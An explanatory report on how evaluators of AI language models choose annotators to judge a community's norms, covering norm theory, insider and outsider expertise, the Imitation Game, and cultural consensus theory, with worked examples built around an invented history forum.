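# Who counts as an expert judge of a community's norms in AI evaluation

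## What is being judged, and by whom?

Developers and researchers increasingly test whether AI systems follow the norms of a particular group, such as an online forum, a profession, a minority or the speakers of a language. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Every such test needs annotators to label items as acceptable or not, or as toxic or not. Some test-makers ask members of the group. Others train outsiders, hire workers through an online platform without asking which groups they belong to, or use a second language model. Annotators can disagree about the same item, so a model's score depends partly on who the annotators are.

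In an invented example, a history forum has a written rule that every answer must cite sources. Someone asks what work in a cotton mill was like in the 1950s, and a user replies with a vivid, funny story about her grandmother's time in one. The story collects 2,000 upvotes, but the moderators, volunteers who enforce the rules, delete it. A passer-by who followed a link from elsewhere on the site thinks it was the best thing on the page and doesn't understand why it was removed. A company then wants to know whether its model can identify which answers suit this forum. It gives the model the grandmother story, and the model labels it "acceptable". The passer-by would call that label correct, the moderators would call it wrong, and nobody has asked the forum's regular users.

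The invented case closely resembles a real one. Gilbert (2020), in *I run the world's largest historical outreach project*, studied r/AskHistorians, a history forum on Reddit, using interviews, observation and the full comment log of one very popular thread. Of the thread's 723 comments, 39 stayed up. In one deleted comment, a self-described non-historian who had come from Reddit's general front page said they would have preferred speculation or anecdotes to a page of deletions. (The real forum bans anecdotes outright but requires sources only if a reader asks, so the invented one is stricter about sources.) Regulars seem to hold a very different view. In a census run by the moderators, 91.6% of respondents thought the level of moderation was about right, though only 3,893 of some 500,000 subscribers answered, and people who dislike the moderation had less reason to fill in the moderators'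 form.

### What a norm is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules for what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. In this report, a community norm is a shared standard of what is acceptable in a group, which members follow and expect one another to follow. This definition combines several conditions, and a group can meet some of them without meeting the others.

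Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished what most people do (the descriptive norm) from what most people approve or disapprove of (the injunctive norm). In their first experiment, they either cleaned the floor of a hospital parking garage or covered it in litter, tucked a handbill under each car's windscreen wiper, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. There were no bins. On the clean floor 11% dropped the handbill, and on the littered floor 41% did. When an accomplice had just thrown a handbill down in front of them, which drew their attention to the state of the floor, the figures were 6% and 54%. Most people disapprove of littering, and that disapproval was presumably the same in both conditions, but the evidence of what others had done differed.

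This matters for anyone who wants to infer norms from a behavioural trace, a record of what a community did, such as its votes, removals and edits. The litter on the floor was a good trace, but an observer who concluded from it that people found littering acceptable would have been wrong.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By* also depends on what members believe about each other. A rule is a social norm in a population, for a given type of situation, if a large enough part of the population knows the rule and prefers to follow it on two conditions. The first is that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation). The second is that they believe enough others expect them to follow it, and may penalize them if they don't (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth is not a social norm by this definition, because people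 do it regardless of what they think others do.

Two of her examples show how watching behaviour or asking for opinions can each miss a norm. The Ik, hunter-gatherers short of food, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. An observer would not have seen them returning favours, but a norm of returning favours explains why they worked at night. In the other example, women wear a veil because each believes the others expect it of her, even where many privately dislike it. A survey of private opinion there would find little support for the norm, even though everyone follows it.

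A regular on the forum may enjoy the grandmother story, know that the other regulars expect sources, and hold back similar stories of her own. The passer-by also enjoys the story, but Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, and the passer-by does not belong to the forum's.

She also distinguishes social norms from codified rules, which carry formal penalties. Gilbert makes a similar distinction on Reddit, where moderators enforce rules with removals and bans and users enforce norms with downvotes. Norms and rules can differ. For example, many people on r/AskHistorians add sources without being asked, which is more than the written rule requires.

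Upvotes are plentiful, but they may be a poor guide to a community's norms. *VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) used upvotes minus downvotes to measure what 13 Reddit communities prefer, on the reasonable ground that most norms are unwritten and hard to grasp without first-hand experience. The study also addressed confounding factors such as a comment's timing and topic. But the moderators Gilbert interviewed told her that most voters lack the expertise to judge an answer, that votes follow the voters' biases, and that early comments get more votes whatever their quality. Vote totals also don't separate regulars from visitors, so the 2,000 upvotes on the grandmother story may reflect the preferences of the rest of the site.

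### Communities and categories

A forum is a fairly easy case because its participants are visible. Wenger-Trayner and Wenger-Trayner (2015), in *Introduction to communities of practice*, describe a community of practice as people who share a concern for something they do and get better at it through regular interaction, a description that fits a forum well. They look for a shared domain, joint activity, and a common stock of stories, tools and ways of handling recurring problems. Nurses who discuss cases over lunch qualify, even if they have never thought of themselves as a community. Claims processors at a large insurer qualify only if they interact and learn together, and an empty website does not qualify. So a shared job title is weak evidence of a community of practice, and a profession is one only to the extent that its members deal with each other.

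In *Communities of Practice, Style and Personae*, the linguist Penelope Eckert stresses that membership and practice together define a community of practice. She also complains that some researchers have used the term to justify studying any group of people.

An insider is someone who takes part in the community whose norms are at issue, and anyone else is an outsider, whatever their training. A history professor who has never visited the forum, for example, is an outsider and may well judge the grandmother story by the standards of a university seminar.

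Demographic categories and nations are harder cases, yet most research on culture in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests language models, starts from them. According to *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of that research, 72.8% of the papers covered use language as their main stand-in for culture, 22.2% use a country or region, and 5% use something else. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises benchmarks, or standard tests, built this way, including SeaExam, which puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Brubaker's *Ethnicity without groups* (2003) had already criticised "groupism" in the study of ethnicity and looked for ways to describe ethnicity without picturing bounded groups.

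Some evidence suggests that the problem affects the labels. *Whose Norms?* (2026), a study of how people and models judge everyday conduct across countries, reports that people agreed with each other least when the scenario came from their own country. The study's explanation is that familiarity makes norms feel more negotiable. Locals may also disagree more because they know, as foreigners do not, that their country contains many communities with different norms.

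National norms can still exist. Bicchieri allows the population that holds a norm to be as large as a nation, and *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) treats language and country as useful but partial indicators of culture. But someone has to show that the people in a category share the same expectations, and their nationality alone does not show this. Even a common subject is weak evidence of shared norms. Park and colleagues found that r/askscience has a strong preference for very supportive comments compared with its spin-off r/shittyaskscience. A woman in Leeds has never taken part in anything with most other women, so it is not obvious which shared standard she would know as an insider.

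### Five kinds of judge, three questions

Five kinds of judge could rule on the grandmother story. A regular is an insider. A moderator is usually an insider too, and can enforce a ruling. On the real forum, moderators also decide who earns an expert badge. They look for answers with depth, legitimate sources and full context, and they settle doubtful cases among themselves, according to Perspectives on History (2016), the American Historical Association's magazine. A trained outsider has studied the forum's rules, or a codebook that researchers wrote, without taking part in the forum. A crowdworker is an annotator whom researchers recruit through an online labour platform such as Mechanical Turk or Prolific, usually without regard to forum membership. An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares the outputs of other models.

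Anyone on that list can answer three different questions about an item:

- What do you think of it? (direct judgment)
- What would the group think of it? (perspective-taking)
- Does it break the written rule?

A regular who is asked all three questions says that she liked the story, that she is sure most regulars would want it removed, and that it breaks the rule because it cites nothing. The passer-by says that he loved it, supposes from the votes that the forum loved it too, and agrees that it breaks the rule once somebody shows him the rule. They disagree only about what the group would think. An evaluation based on either of the other two questions would record perfect agreement between them, but one based on personal opinions would mark the story acceptable and one based on the rule would mark it unacceptable.

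If the author had added a link to a newspaper article confirming that the mill existed, the answer would have satisfied the rule as literally written. The regulars would still have objected, because a family story with a link under it is not what they mean by a sourced answer. A judge who knew only the rule would therefore get the norm wrong.

Experiments confirm that the wording of the question changes the labels. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and agreed with each other 73.9% of the time on average. The second group used detailed guidelines to answer whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and agreed 93.7% of the time. The third group answered the criteria question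 with only a short definition and agreed 72.5% of the time, no more than the first group. The posts that the third group disagreed about also did not differ systematically from those that the first group disagreed about. People asked to apply a rule therefore seem to fall back on their own opinion when they are given little detail about it.

Even when a rule is clear, "this answer cites no source" and "this answer breaks the sourcing rule" are different labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote a comment policy for an imaginary forum, based on three forbidden features, and had Mechanical Turk workers judge 2,000 snippets of text. For each snippet, 20 workers only ticked which features were present, while another 20 saw the policy and said whether the comment broke it. Logically the answers should match, since any forbidden feature is a violation,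 but workers reported features more readily than violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for comments and between 15 and 20 for a school-meals policy. The policies were invented and belonged to no community, so none of the workers could be insiders, and the results don't show how a community's regulars would apply their own rule.

*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) sensibly recommends recruiting annotators with an insider's perspective when the definition is partly up to them, and using third parties when a precise codebook settles the definition. This advice depends on the quality of the codebook, so if most of a forum's norms are unwritten, someone who knows them must first write them down.

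### Reference labels, agreement and ceilings

To score a model, test-makers need a reference label, the answer they count as correct. Many papers call it the gold label or ground truth. For the grandmother story, it could be the moderators' decision to remove it, the vote total, or some average of what the regulars say.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, take the last route, and state it exactly. For an item x and a group g, the reference is the mean direct judgment of the group's members:

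f*(x, g) = E[Y_h(x)]

Here h is a randomly chosen member of the group and Y_h(x) is that member's own verdict, from 0 to 1. In the data on toxic comments, at least 50 crowdworkers from the relevant group gave their own judgment of each comment. If 30 of 50 women call a comment toxic, the reference label for women is 0.6. Separate human and machine annotators then tried to estimate these labels.

This makes sense for toxicity, where the goal is to learn how people feel about a comment. The formula fits a forum's norms less well. If 60% of the regulars privately enjoyed the grandmother story, the formula gives it 0.6 for acceptability, even if all of them expect the moderators to remove it. In Bicchieri's terms, the formula averages personal opinions and leaves out expectations.

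Researchers usually check labels by measuring inter-annotator agreement, how often annotators give the same label. Raw percentages flatter, since two people who both say "keep" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a regular and a passer-by each judge the same ten answers. They agree to keep six and remove one. The regular keeps one that the passer-by removes, and removes two that the passer-by keeps. They agree on 7 of 10, so observed agreement is 0.70. The regular kept 7 and the passer-by 8, so by chance they would both keep an answer 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the time and both remove one 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of the time, for an expected agreement of 0.62. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance,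 so their 70% agreement is only a little better than chance.

Röttger and colleagues' agreement figures also shrink when corrected for chance. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.20 for the personal-view group and 0.78 for the group with guidelines. The first value implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the personal-view group, so its 73.9% is a small gain.

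High kappa does not make annotators right about a community, either. A dozen passers-by who all love the grandmother story would agree perfectly.

A human baseline is the score that a particular group of people gets on a test. It becomes a human ceiling when test-makers treat it as the highest attainable score, or the highest meaningful one. Suppose crowdworkers match a forum's moderators on 70% of decisions and a model matches them on 75%. The model looks better than humans if the crowdworkers' score is the ceiling. But if someone who had been a regular on the forum for five years would have scored 95%, the model is still much worse than an experienced member at applying the forum's norms.

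## What makes a person competent to judge a group's norms?

The five-year regular who scores 95% may do so because she is a member, because she has been one for five years, or because she paid attention while others skimmed. A test-maker has to know which of these matters before recruiting anyone. Sociologists, anthropologists and philosophers have long argued over a version of this problem, mostly by asking who can study a people and understand them correctly.

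### Does it take one to know one?

The simplest answer is that only members can know a group. The American sociologist Robert Merton called this the Insider doctrine. His main case in *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972) was the call for a "black social science", which he treated as a model for similar claims based on sex, age, religion or nationality. The strong form of the doctrine holds that members have some knowledge outsiders can't get, however hard they work. A weaker form holds only that members have an advantage. Merton also described an opposite Outsider doctrine, which holds that only someone detached from a group can see it clearly.

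Merton objected to the Insider doctrine because everyone has more than one status. A person might be black, a woman, a doctor, a Georgian and over sixty. If only black people can understand black people, then by the same reasoning only women can understand women, and a black man cannot understand black women. Adding "doctor" and "Georgian" shrinks the pool of qualified people further. The doctrine gives no reason to stop at any particular point, so Merton concluded that a claim to knowledge based on a single affiliation is unstable. The Outsider doctrine has the same problem, since a person detached from one group belongs to others.

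This is a good argument against exclusive access, but it has little force against the weaker claim. The history forum's regulars might include a Tudor specialist, a retired bus driver and a teenager who likes Rome, and they could still share a lot of knowledge that a passer-by lacks, though this would need to be measured.

The anthropologist Kirin Narayan reached a similar conclusion from her own career. She grew up in Bombay with an Indian father and an American mother, trained in the United States, and returned to India for fieldwork, so her profession regarded her as a "native" anthropologist. In *How Native Is a "Native" Anthropologist?*, Narayan (1993) objected that the label makes people insiders whatever their background. A university researcher in a Himalayan village differs from the villagers in schooling and usually in class, and can leave the village. Such differences, or how long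 two people have known each other, may matter more than a shared nationality, depending on the situation. *Denaturalizing Ethnographic Epistemology* adds that treating "native" expertise as the cure for white domination of anthropology leaves the opposition between white and native largely intact.

Narayan's point applies to crowdwork. If a company wants to know what is polite in rural Bihar and filters an online platform for annotators in India, it may well get a software graduate in Bangalore.

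People often confuse the Insider doctrine with standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers developed from the 1970s. Standpoint theorists hold that a person's social position affects what she can easily find out, and that people with less power are sometimes better placed to know certain things. A live-in cleaner, for example, has to learn what both her employers and her own family expect, while her employers can get by without knowing anything about her family.

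Two different claims might follow from this:

- Her position gives her knowledge automatically. Being a cleaner is enough to understand how the household works.
- Her position gives her a starting point. She runs into problems her employers never notice, and she can turn that experience into knowledge by thinking about it, comparing notes with other cleaners and checking her conclusions.

Sandra Harding, in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (1992), and Alison Wylie, in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), defend the claim about starting points but reject the claim about automatic knowledge. Harding wants research to begin from the lives of marginalised people, and thinks people who don't live those lives can learn to do it. Wylie also denies that members of a social category must share an essential nature.

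The difference matters for recruitment. If position gave knowledge automatically, a test-maker could check that an annotator is a member and stop there. If it gives only a starting point, membership is a good reason to consider someone, and the test-maker still has to find out what she knows. (Whether a knowledgeable member may speak for the others is a question about authority, and it is where the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's criticism of deference belongs.)

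### Describing a norm from inside and outside

In the 1950s the linguist Kenneth Pike gave anthropologists a vocabulary for two ways of describing behaviour. He started from speech sounds. Phonetics classifies sounds by their physical properties, and phonemics by the differences that matter within a particular language. The "p" in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the "p" in "spin" does not. English speakers treat them as the same sound, and most have never noticed the difference. In Hindi the puff of air distinguishes *phal* ("fruit") from *pal* ("moment").

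According to the encyclopedia entry *Emic and etic*, Pike shortened "phonemic" and "phonetic" to "emic" and "etic" and applied the contrast to behaviour in general. An etic description uses the observer's own categories, which can be applied to any group, while an emic description uses the distinctions that matter to the people being described. Pike thought an observer could take either standpoint and that each was useful for some purposes. An outsider can therefore produce an emic account, and doing so takes more than transcribing what members say.

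"Contains a link" is an etic category, which a program could apply to any forum. "Properly sourced" is an emic one. The grandmother story with a newspaper link attached fits the first category but not the second. The case of the two p's also shows why interviews with members can mislead. English speakers use the sound system of English well, but few could state its rules. A forum regular may likewise sort a hundred answers correctly and then explain poorly how she did it.

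After Bronisław Malinowski's private field diary was published, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz asked what an outsider has to do to understand people in their own terms. Malinowski had made the native's point of view the goal of fieldwork, but the diary revealed that he had often disliked the people he lived among. That he had still understood so much about them suggested that understanding people doesn't require feeling warmly toward them.

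Geertz (1974), in *From the Native's Point of View*, answered with a distinction he borrowed from the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut. Experience-near concepts, such as "love", are ones people use without effort to describe what they and others feel or do. Experience-distant concepts are ones specialists use for their own purposes, such as "object cathexis", a psychoanalytic term for emotional investment in someone. An ethnographer who uses only experience-near concepts gets lost in detail, and one who uses only experience-distant concepts ends up with jargon. Geertz wanted ethnographers to use both, so that an account of witchcraft, for example, would take in how witches understand it without being limited to that understanding.

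Geertz's method is to go back and forth between the parts and the whole. To follow baseball, a newcomer has to know what an inning is, and to understand an inning she needs some idea of the game. Geertz thought she could learn this from what the players say and do in front of each other, without knowing their private thoughts. That is encouraging for outsiders, but Geertz offered no test for telling a correct interpretation from an elegant but wrong one. An evaluation needs such a test because it scores a model against the interpreter's conclusions.

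In practice fieldworkers lean heavily on a few well-placed members, whom they call key informants. Tremblay (1957), in *The Key Informant Technique*, set out what to look for:

- a role in the community that exposes the person to the relevant information
- knowledge, meaning that the person has absorbed that information
- willingness to share it
- the ability to communicate it
- impartiality, or at least biases that the researcher knows about

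Before talking to a potential informant, a researcher can establish only the person's role in the group. The other qualifications emerge in conversation, so choosing an informant takes time and some false starts. Filtering by country, age and sex on a crowdwork platform usually establishes only a small part of that role.

A forum moderator scores well on two of the criteria on Tremblay's list, role and knowledge, since she sees the removed comments that regulars don't. Her impartiality is more doubtful if the question is whether her own removals were right. The list doesn't require an informant to be typical, and a moderator who has thought about sourcing every day for six years is valuable because most members haven't done that.

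### Learning to talk like a member

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have the most developed account of how an outsider might learn what members know. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do what a group of specialists does, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as the specialists do. Someone who builds gravitational-wave detectors has both, while a sociologist who has spent years among the builders may have only interactional expertise. Collins (2004) argued in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that a person could learn to say everything there is to say about riding a bicycle without ever having ridden one.

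Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace part of the idea to Collins's fieldwork. From the mid-1990s he spent years among gravitational-wave physicists and gradually began joining in their technical arguments. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect these waves. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise far enough, and that the full-size detector would reach its target simply by being 4 kilometres long. Collins asked whether the prototype had been using "power recycling", a configuration that the full-size detector would need, and it had not. He then asked whether changing the configuration could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but considered such noise a technical nuisance, not a fundamental problem.

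Collins had never built a detector. He knew which question would be awkward because he had spent years listening to physicists disagree.

Collins and Evans base this on what they call the separation principle. A group needs both practice and talk to develop its way of seeing the world, but an individual can acquire that understanding through talk alone. They extend this to a "strong interactional hypothesis" that, in principle, no test using only language could distinguish a person with maximal interactional expertise from a practitioner. They admit that the hypothesis is very hard to test, because someone who fails may have had too little exposure, and someone who passes may have picked up some practical experience. Their original example was a woman, almost totally disabled from birth, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as completely fluent in conversation, but they concede that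 his account is not reliable evidence for this purpose.

Others have found the concept hard to define. Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, called the distinction fruitful but found substantial inconsistencies and needless vagueness in how Collins and Evans had used it. The philosophers Plaisance and Kennedy preferred a looser definition, which would cover anyone able to interact "interestingly" with the experts and would bring more lay people into scientific decisions. Collins and Evans replied that this would let in people who merely feel strongly, such as parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism and who had a large stake in the issue but no contact with the specialists' discussions. The stricter definition is more useful for choosing judges, because a definition that admits everyone who cares about a community gives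 no basis for choosing among them.

### The Imitation Game

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. In the standard design, three people sit apart and exchange typed messages. One is a judge from the target group, another is a member of the group who answers honestly, and the third is an outsider who pretends to be a member. The judge makes up her own questions, usually six to eight, then says who she thinks is the pretender, how sure she is and why. If pretenders have absorbed the group's way of talking, judges should do no better than chance.

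The first experiments, which began in 2004, used colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing a reference note. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about red lights and green apples, so they should be able to pass as people who see colour. People without perfect pitch seldom hear much from people who have it, so they should fail when they pretend to have it. They might not guess that a familiar song in the wrong key can be unpleasant to listen to. Collins, Evans and two colleagues published the results in 2006. As predicted, judges could not reliably pick out the colour-blind people pretending to see colour, but could pick out the people pretending to have perfect pitch.

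*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) recounts a later experiment with the same lopsided pattern, in which blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. This is probably because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people rarely talk to anyone blind. The result fits the standpoint theorists' example of the cleaner who knows her employers' world better than they know hers. It also suggests that the usual arrangement in annotation, where workers from a majority judge a minority's norms, is harder than the reverse.

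Collins took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to him and to another physicist, and nine more physicists read the two sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell them apart, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. This is an impressive result for a sociologist, but the organisers had banned mathematical questions, left out personal ones (such as who had supervised his doctorate) and edited the answers to hide differences in style. The test involved only one man and seven questions, so it shows that such fluency is possible but not how common it is.

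Arsal and colleagues changed the design to make judges easier to compare. In the original game, each judge asks different questions, some much harder than others, and sees two answers side by side. In the new version, eight blind and eight sighted people described their thoughts while crossing a street, once honestly and once while pretending to belong to the other group. Different participants then read the transcripts one at a time and labelled each as genuine or pretended. These judges were blind people, sighted people with little contact with the blind, and sighted mobility specialists, who work in the education and rehabilitation of blind people. The three groups correspond closely to insiders, casual outsiders and outsiders with long professional exposure.

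The analysis separates a judge's skill from her readiness to believe people:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of genuine accounts a judge accepts as genuine, and the false-alarm rate is the share of pretended ones she accepts. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, and d′ is the difference between the two positions. A judge who accepts 8 of 10 genuine accounts and 3 of 10 pretended ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.4. A more trusting judge who accepts 8 of 10 of each kind has a d′ of 0, although she accepts just as many genuine accounts. Arsal and colleagues concluded that immersion in a group can give people some of its unspoken knowledge. Their subject, street-crossing by blind people, is narrow and partly a physical skill, so the size of any effect may not carry over to a forum's rules.

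### Ten years or ten minutes

Collins and Evans rank immersion on a rough scale and set no minimum. Deep, lifelong exposure ranks highest, as with blind people among the sighted. Next is lifelong but shallower contact, such as that between men and women in liberal societies, followed by immersion for a large part of a life, as with the chronically ill, the decade or so that Collins spent with physicists, and the one or two years of an ordinary fieldworker. They expect that most fieldworkers could not pass an Imitation Game, and suggest asking which questions a fieldworker would fail and whether those failures matter for the job at hand.

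Classroom teaching doesn't count on this account. A student who does well in a physics course has learned physics as teachers present it, which differs from how researchers talk to each other. Similarly, an annotator who has spent an afternoon with a codebook knows only what its writers managed to put in it. A crowdworker who reads two paragraphs about the forum has spent perhaps ten minutes learning about it.

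Forums may be easier to learn than physics, though. Most of what members do on a forum is write, so talk and practice are nearly the same thing, and anyone can read the record. Someone who has read r/AskHistorians every day for three years without posting is still an outsider, but she would probably judge the grandmother story at least as well as a member who joined last month. She still lacks the correction that comes from having an answer deleted and being told why.

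### What a competent judge has to know

These accounts point to several abilities that a single word like "expertise" hides, and a person can have some without the others.

One kind of competence is understanding how members talk, which includes knowing what they mean by "sourced" and when they are joking. The Imitation Game roughly measures this understanding, which people seem to gain mainly through long exposure to the group.

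A judge needs more expertise to apply the norm to new cases. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper linking bursts of gamma rays to his early claims to have detected gravitational waves. It looked like any other physics paper, but specialists ignored it. Collins and Evans treat the ability to recognise such a paper unaided as a minimum for interactional expertise. Likewise, a forum judge has to recognise a bad answer that looks like a good one.

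Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that language models lack this skill because they have never spent time face to face with a group of experts. The team gave custom versions of ChatGPT ten papers each from viXra, an archive of fringe physics, with instructions to treat the papers as authoritative. Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. One question was whether a constant from crystal physics could express the fine structure constant, a basic number in atomic physics. The custom version answered yes, and both physicists gave it 0. The ordinary version, GPT-5.1, answered that there was no known relationship and scored 7 and 8.

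That shows how easily someone can set up a model to mislead people, but it is poor evidence that models can't tell fringe from mainstream, since the ordinary version told them apart. Collins and colleagues attribute its success to the mainstream's dominance of technical writing online. The models they tried did worse on an unusual prompt about a black hole of 1,000 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO could not have detected it. A small forum's norms don't dominate the internet either, so a model may have less to go on when judging them.

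Knowing the reasons for a norm also makes a person more competent to judge it. A judge who knows that the forum wants sources so that readers can check a historical claim will see at once that a link proving the mill existed doesn't help. Members don't always know the reasons for their norms, just as English speakers usually can't explain how they pronounce their p's, and a historian of the forum might know them better than most regulars.

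Knowing how views are spread through the group is another kind of knowledge, because it concerns the other members and not the item. Bicchieri's veiled women understand the talk and apply the norm correctly, but each may be wrong about how many of the others privately dislike the norm, which an outsider with a good survey would know more accurately.

Well-placed observers can sometimes judge a group accurately without a survey. Donald Campbell (1955), in *The Informant in Quantitative Research*, asked three informants to rank ten submarine crews by morale, and compared their rankings with anonymous ballots from every crew member. The correlation was about 0.9, although the informants did not serve on the boats. Ten crews is a small sample, and ranking whole crews is easier than estimating how a crew would split over a particular incident. Campbell could also check his informants against the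 ballots, whereas a claim about how a norm applies to a case that nobody has ruled on yet is much harder to check.

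## How can judges be tested when there is no answer key?

Three people may all claim to know the history forum's norms and still disagree about a case nobody has ruled on. To tell which of them is competent, a test-maker needs the right answer, but finding that answer requires knowing who is competent.

Anthropologists faced the same problem when their key informants contradicted each other. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) showed that, under certain assumptions, the pattern of agreement among informants is enough to estimate both the culturally correct answers and how well each informant knows them. Their approach is called cultural consensus theory.

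They illustrate the idea with a quiz about tennis. Players will mostly give the same answers because they know the right ones, while non-players will guess and their answers will vary. Someone who had never heard of tennis could therefore pick out the players by comparing the answer sheets. The anthropologist James Boster had already used this reasoning among the Aguaruna. He led people through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with other people also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which suggests that they knew the plants and were not guessing.

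### From agreement to competence

The theory makes three assumptions:

- Every question has one correct answer, and it is the same for all the judges.
- The judges answer independently, so they match only because they know the same answer or happen to guess alike.
- Each judge has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question, which means that the questions are equally hard.

The first assumption excludes questions of taste, and Romney and colleagues warn that the theory does not apply to personal preferences. A test-maker should therefore ask judges "Would the regulars want this removed?" rather than "Do you like this?"

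A judge's competence, D, is the probability that she knows the answer to a question. If she doesn't know, she picks at random among the L options and is right 1/L of the time. A judge with a competence of 0.7 will therefore get, on average, 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 76% of five-option questions right.

Two judges, i and j, give matching answers if they both know the answer, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if neither knows it and they guess alike. Adding up these probabilities gives the share of questions on which they should match:

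M_ij = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L

Rearranging gives the product of their competences:

D_i D_j = (L M_ij − 1)/(L − 1)

The test-maker can count how often two judges' answers match without knowing the correct answers. One pair of judges gives only the product of their competences, but three judges form three pairs, and the three products are enough to work out each judge's competence.

Suppose three people read a hundred answers from the history forum and say, yes or no, whether the regulars would want each one removed. Because there are two options, the product of two judges' competences is 2M − 1, where M is the share of answers on which those two judges agree.

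| Pair of judges | Share of matching answers | Product of competences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Multiplying the two products that involve judge 1 and dividing by the remaining one gives 0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32 = 0.81, the square of her competence. So judge 1 has a competence of 0.9, judge 2 has 0.72/0.9 = 0.8, and judge 3 has 0.36/0.9 = 0.4. Ten judges would form 45 pairs, with only ten unknown competences. Real answers never fit exactly, so in practice a computer finds the competences that fit all the pairs best.

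Each judge's competence then determines how much their vote counts. For yes/no questions the weight is ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], which is 2.94 for judge 1, 2.20 for judge 2 and 0.85 for judge 3. If judge 1 wants to keep the grandmother story and the other two say the regulars would remove it, "remove" wins by 3.04 to 2.94, and the probability that it is right is only 52.5%. If judge 3's competence had been 0.3, judge 1 would have outweighed the other two together. A test-maker who sees a probability so close to 50% can recruit more judges or drop the item. If she had seen only a two-to-one majority, she would have had no reason to do either.

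### Checks against known answers

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they already knew. They gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions on general knowledge and estimated each student's competence only from how often the students' answers matched one another. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The weighted votes recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and even a panel of four students, two of them weak, recovered 37.

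With the full group, the method got only one question wrong, because most students accepted that an actor named Burton played Spartacus in the film. The method cannot distinguish a mistake that most people share from knowledge, so adding more students who believed the same thing would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

If the assumptions hold, small panels are enough. Nine judges with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of settling any given yes/no question correctly at 99% confidence. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a small forum's regulars as judges, since they may be hard to find.

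The method can also show that a group has no shared answers. Weller had asked people in a Guatemalan town which of 27 diseases were contagious and which needed "hot" or "cold" medicines. Many anthropologists took the hot-cold distinction to be a standard belief in Latin America. If everyone draws on the same answer key, a single underlying factor should account for most of the agreement between people. For contagion, the largest factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the next for 8%. For hot and cold, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores on the main factor, which is inconsistent with the theory. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent shared belief about hot and cold medicines.

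They asked only that the largest factor be "several times" the size of the next. Researchers often use a ratio of three to one, which McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, describe as a heuristic. Half of the eight sets of answers they checked fell slightly short of it, yet a consensus model still did well on most of them. Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, proposed a different measure of fit. Besides being too strict for some data, the three-to-one ratio doesn't reliably catch panels with more than one culture.

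### Ten judges with two keys

Suppose a company recruits ten judges for the history forum, and eight turn out to be passers-by while two are regulars. For simplicity, suppose the members of each group always agree with each other. The passers-by think the forum wants lively, plausible answers, but the regulars know it wants sourced ones. The two groups still give the same verdict on 60% of the items, since everyone would remove spam and keep a good, well-sourced essay.

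After correction for guessing, the match rate between a passer-by and a regular is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, and the rate between judges of the same kind is 1. A ten-by-ten table of these values, with ones on the diagonal, has two nonzero eigenvalues (the sizes of its factors), about 8.1 and 1.9. The first is more than four times the second, and every judge scores positively on the main factor, so the panel passes the usual test for a single culture.

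The estimated competences are about 1.0 for each passer-by and 0.26 for each regular. On the 40% of items where the keys differ, the weighted vote always follows the passers-by. A company that used these scores to remove bad annotators would remove the two regulars, who are the only people on the panel who know the forum's norms.

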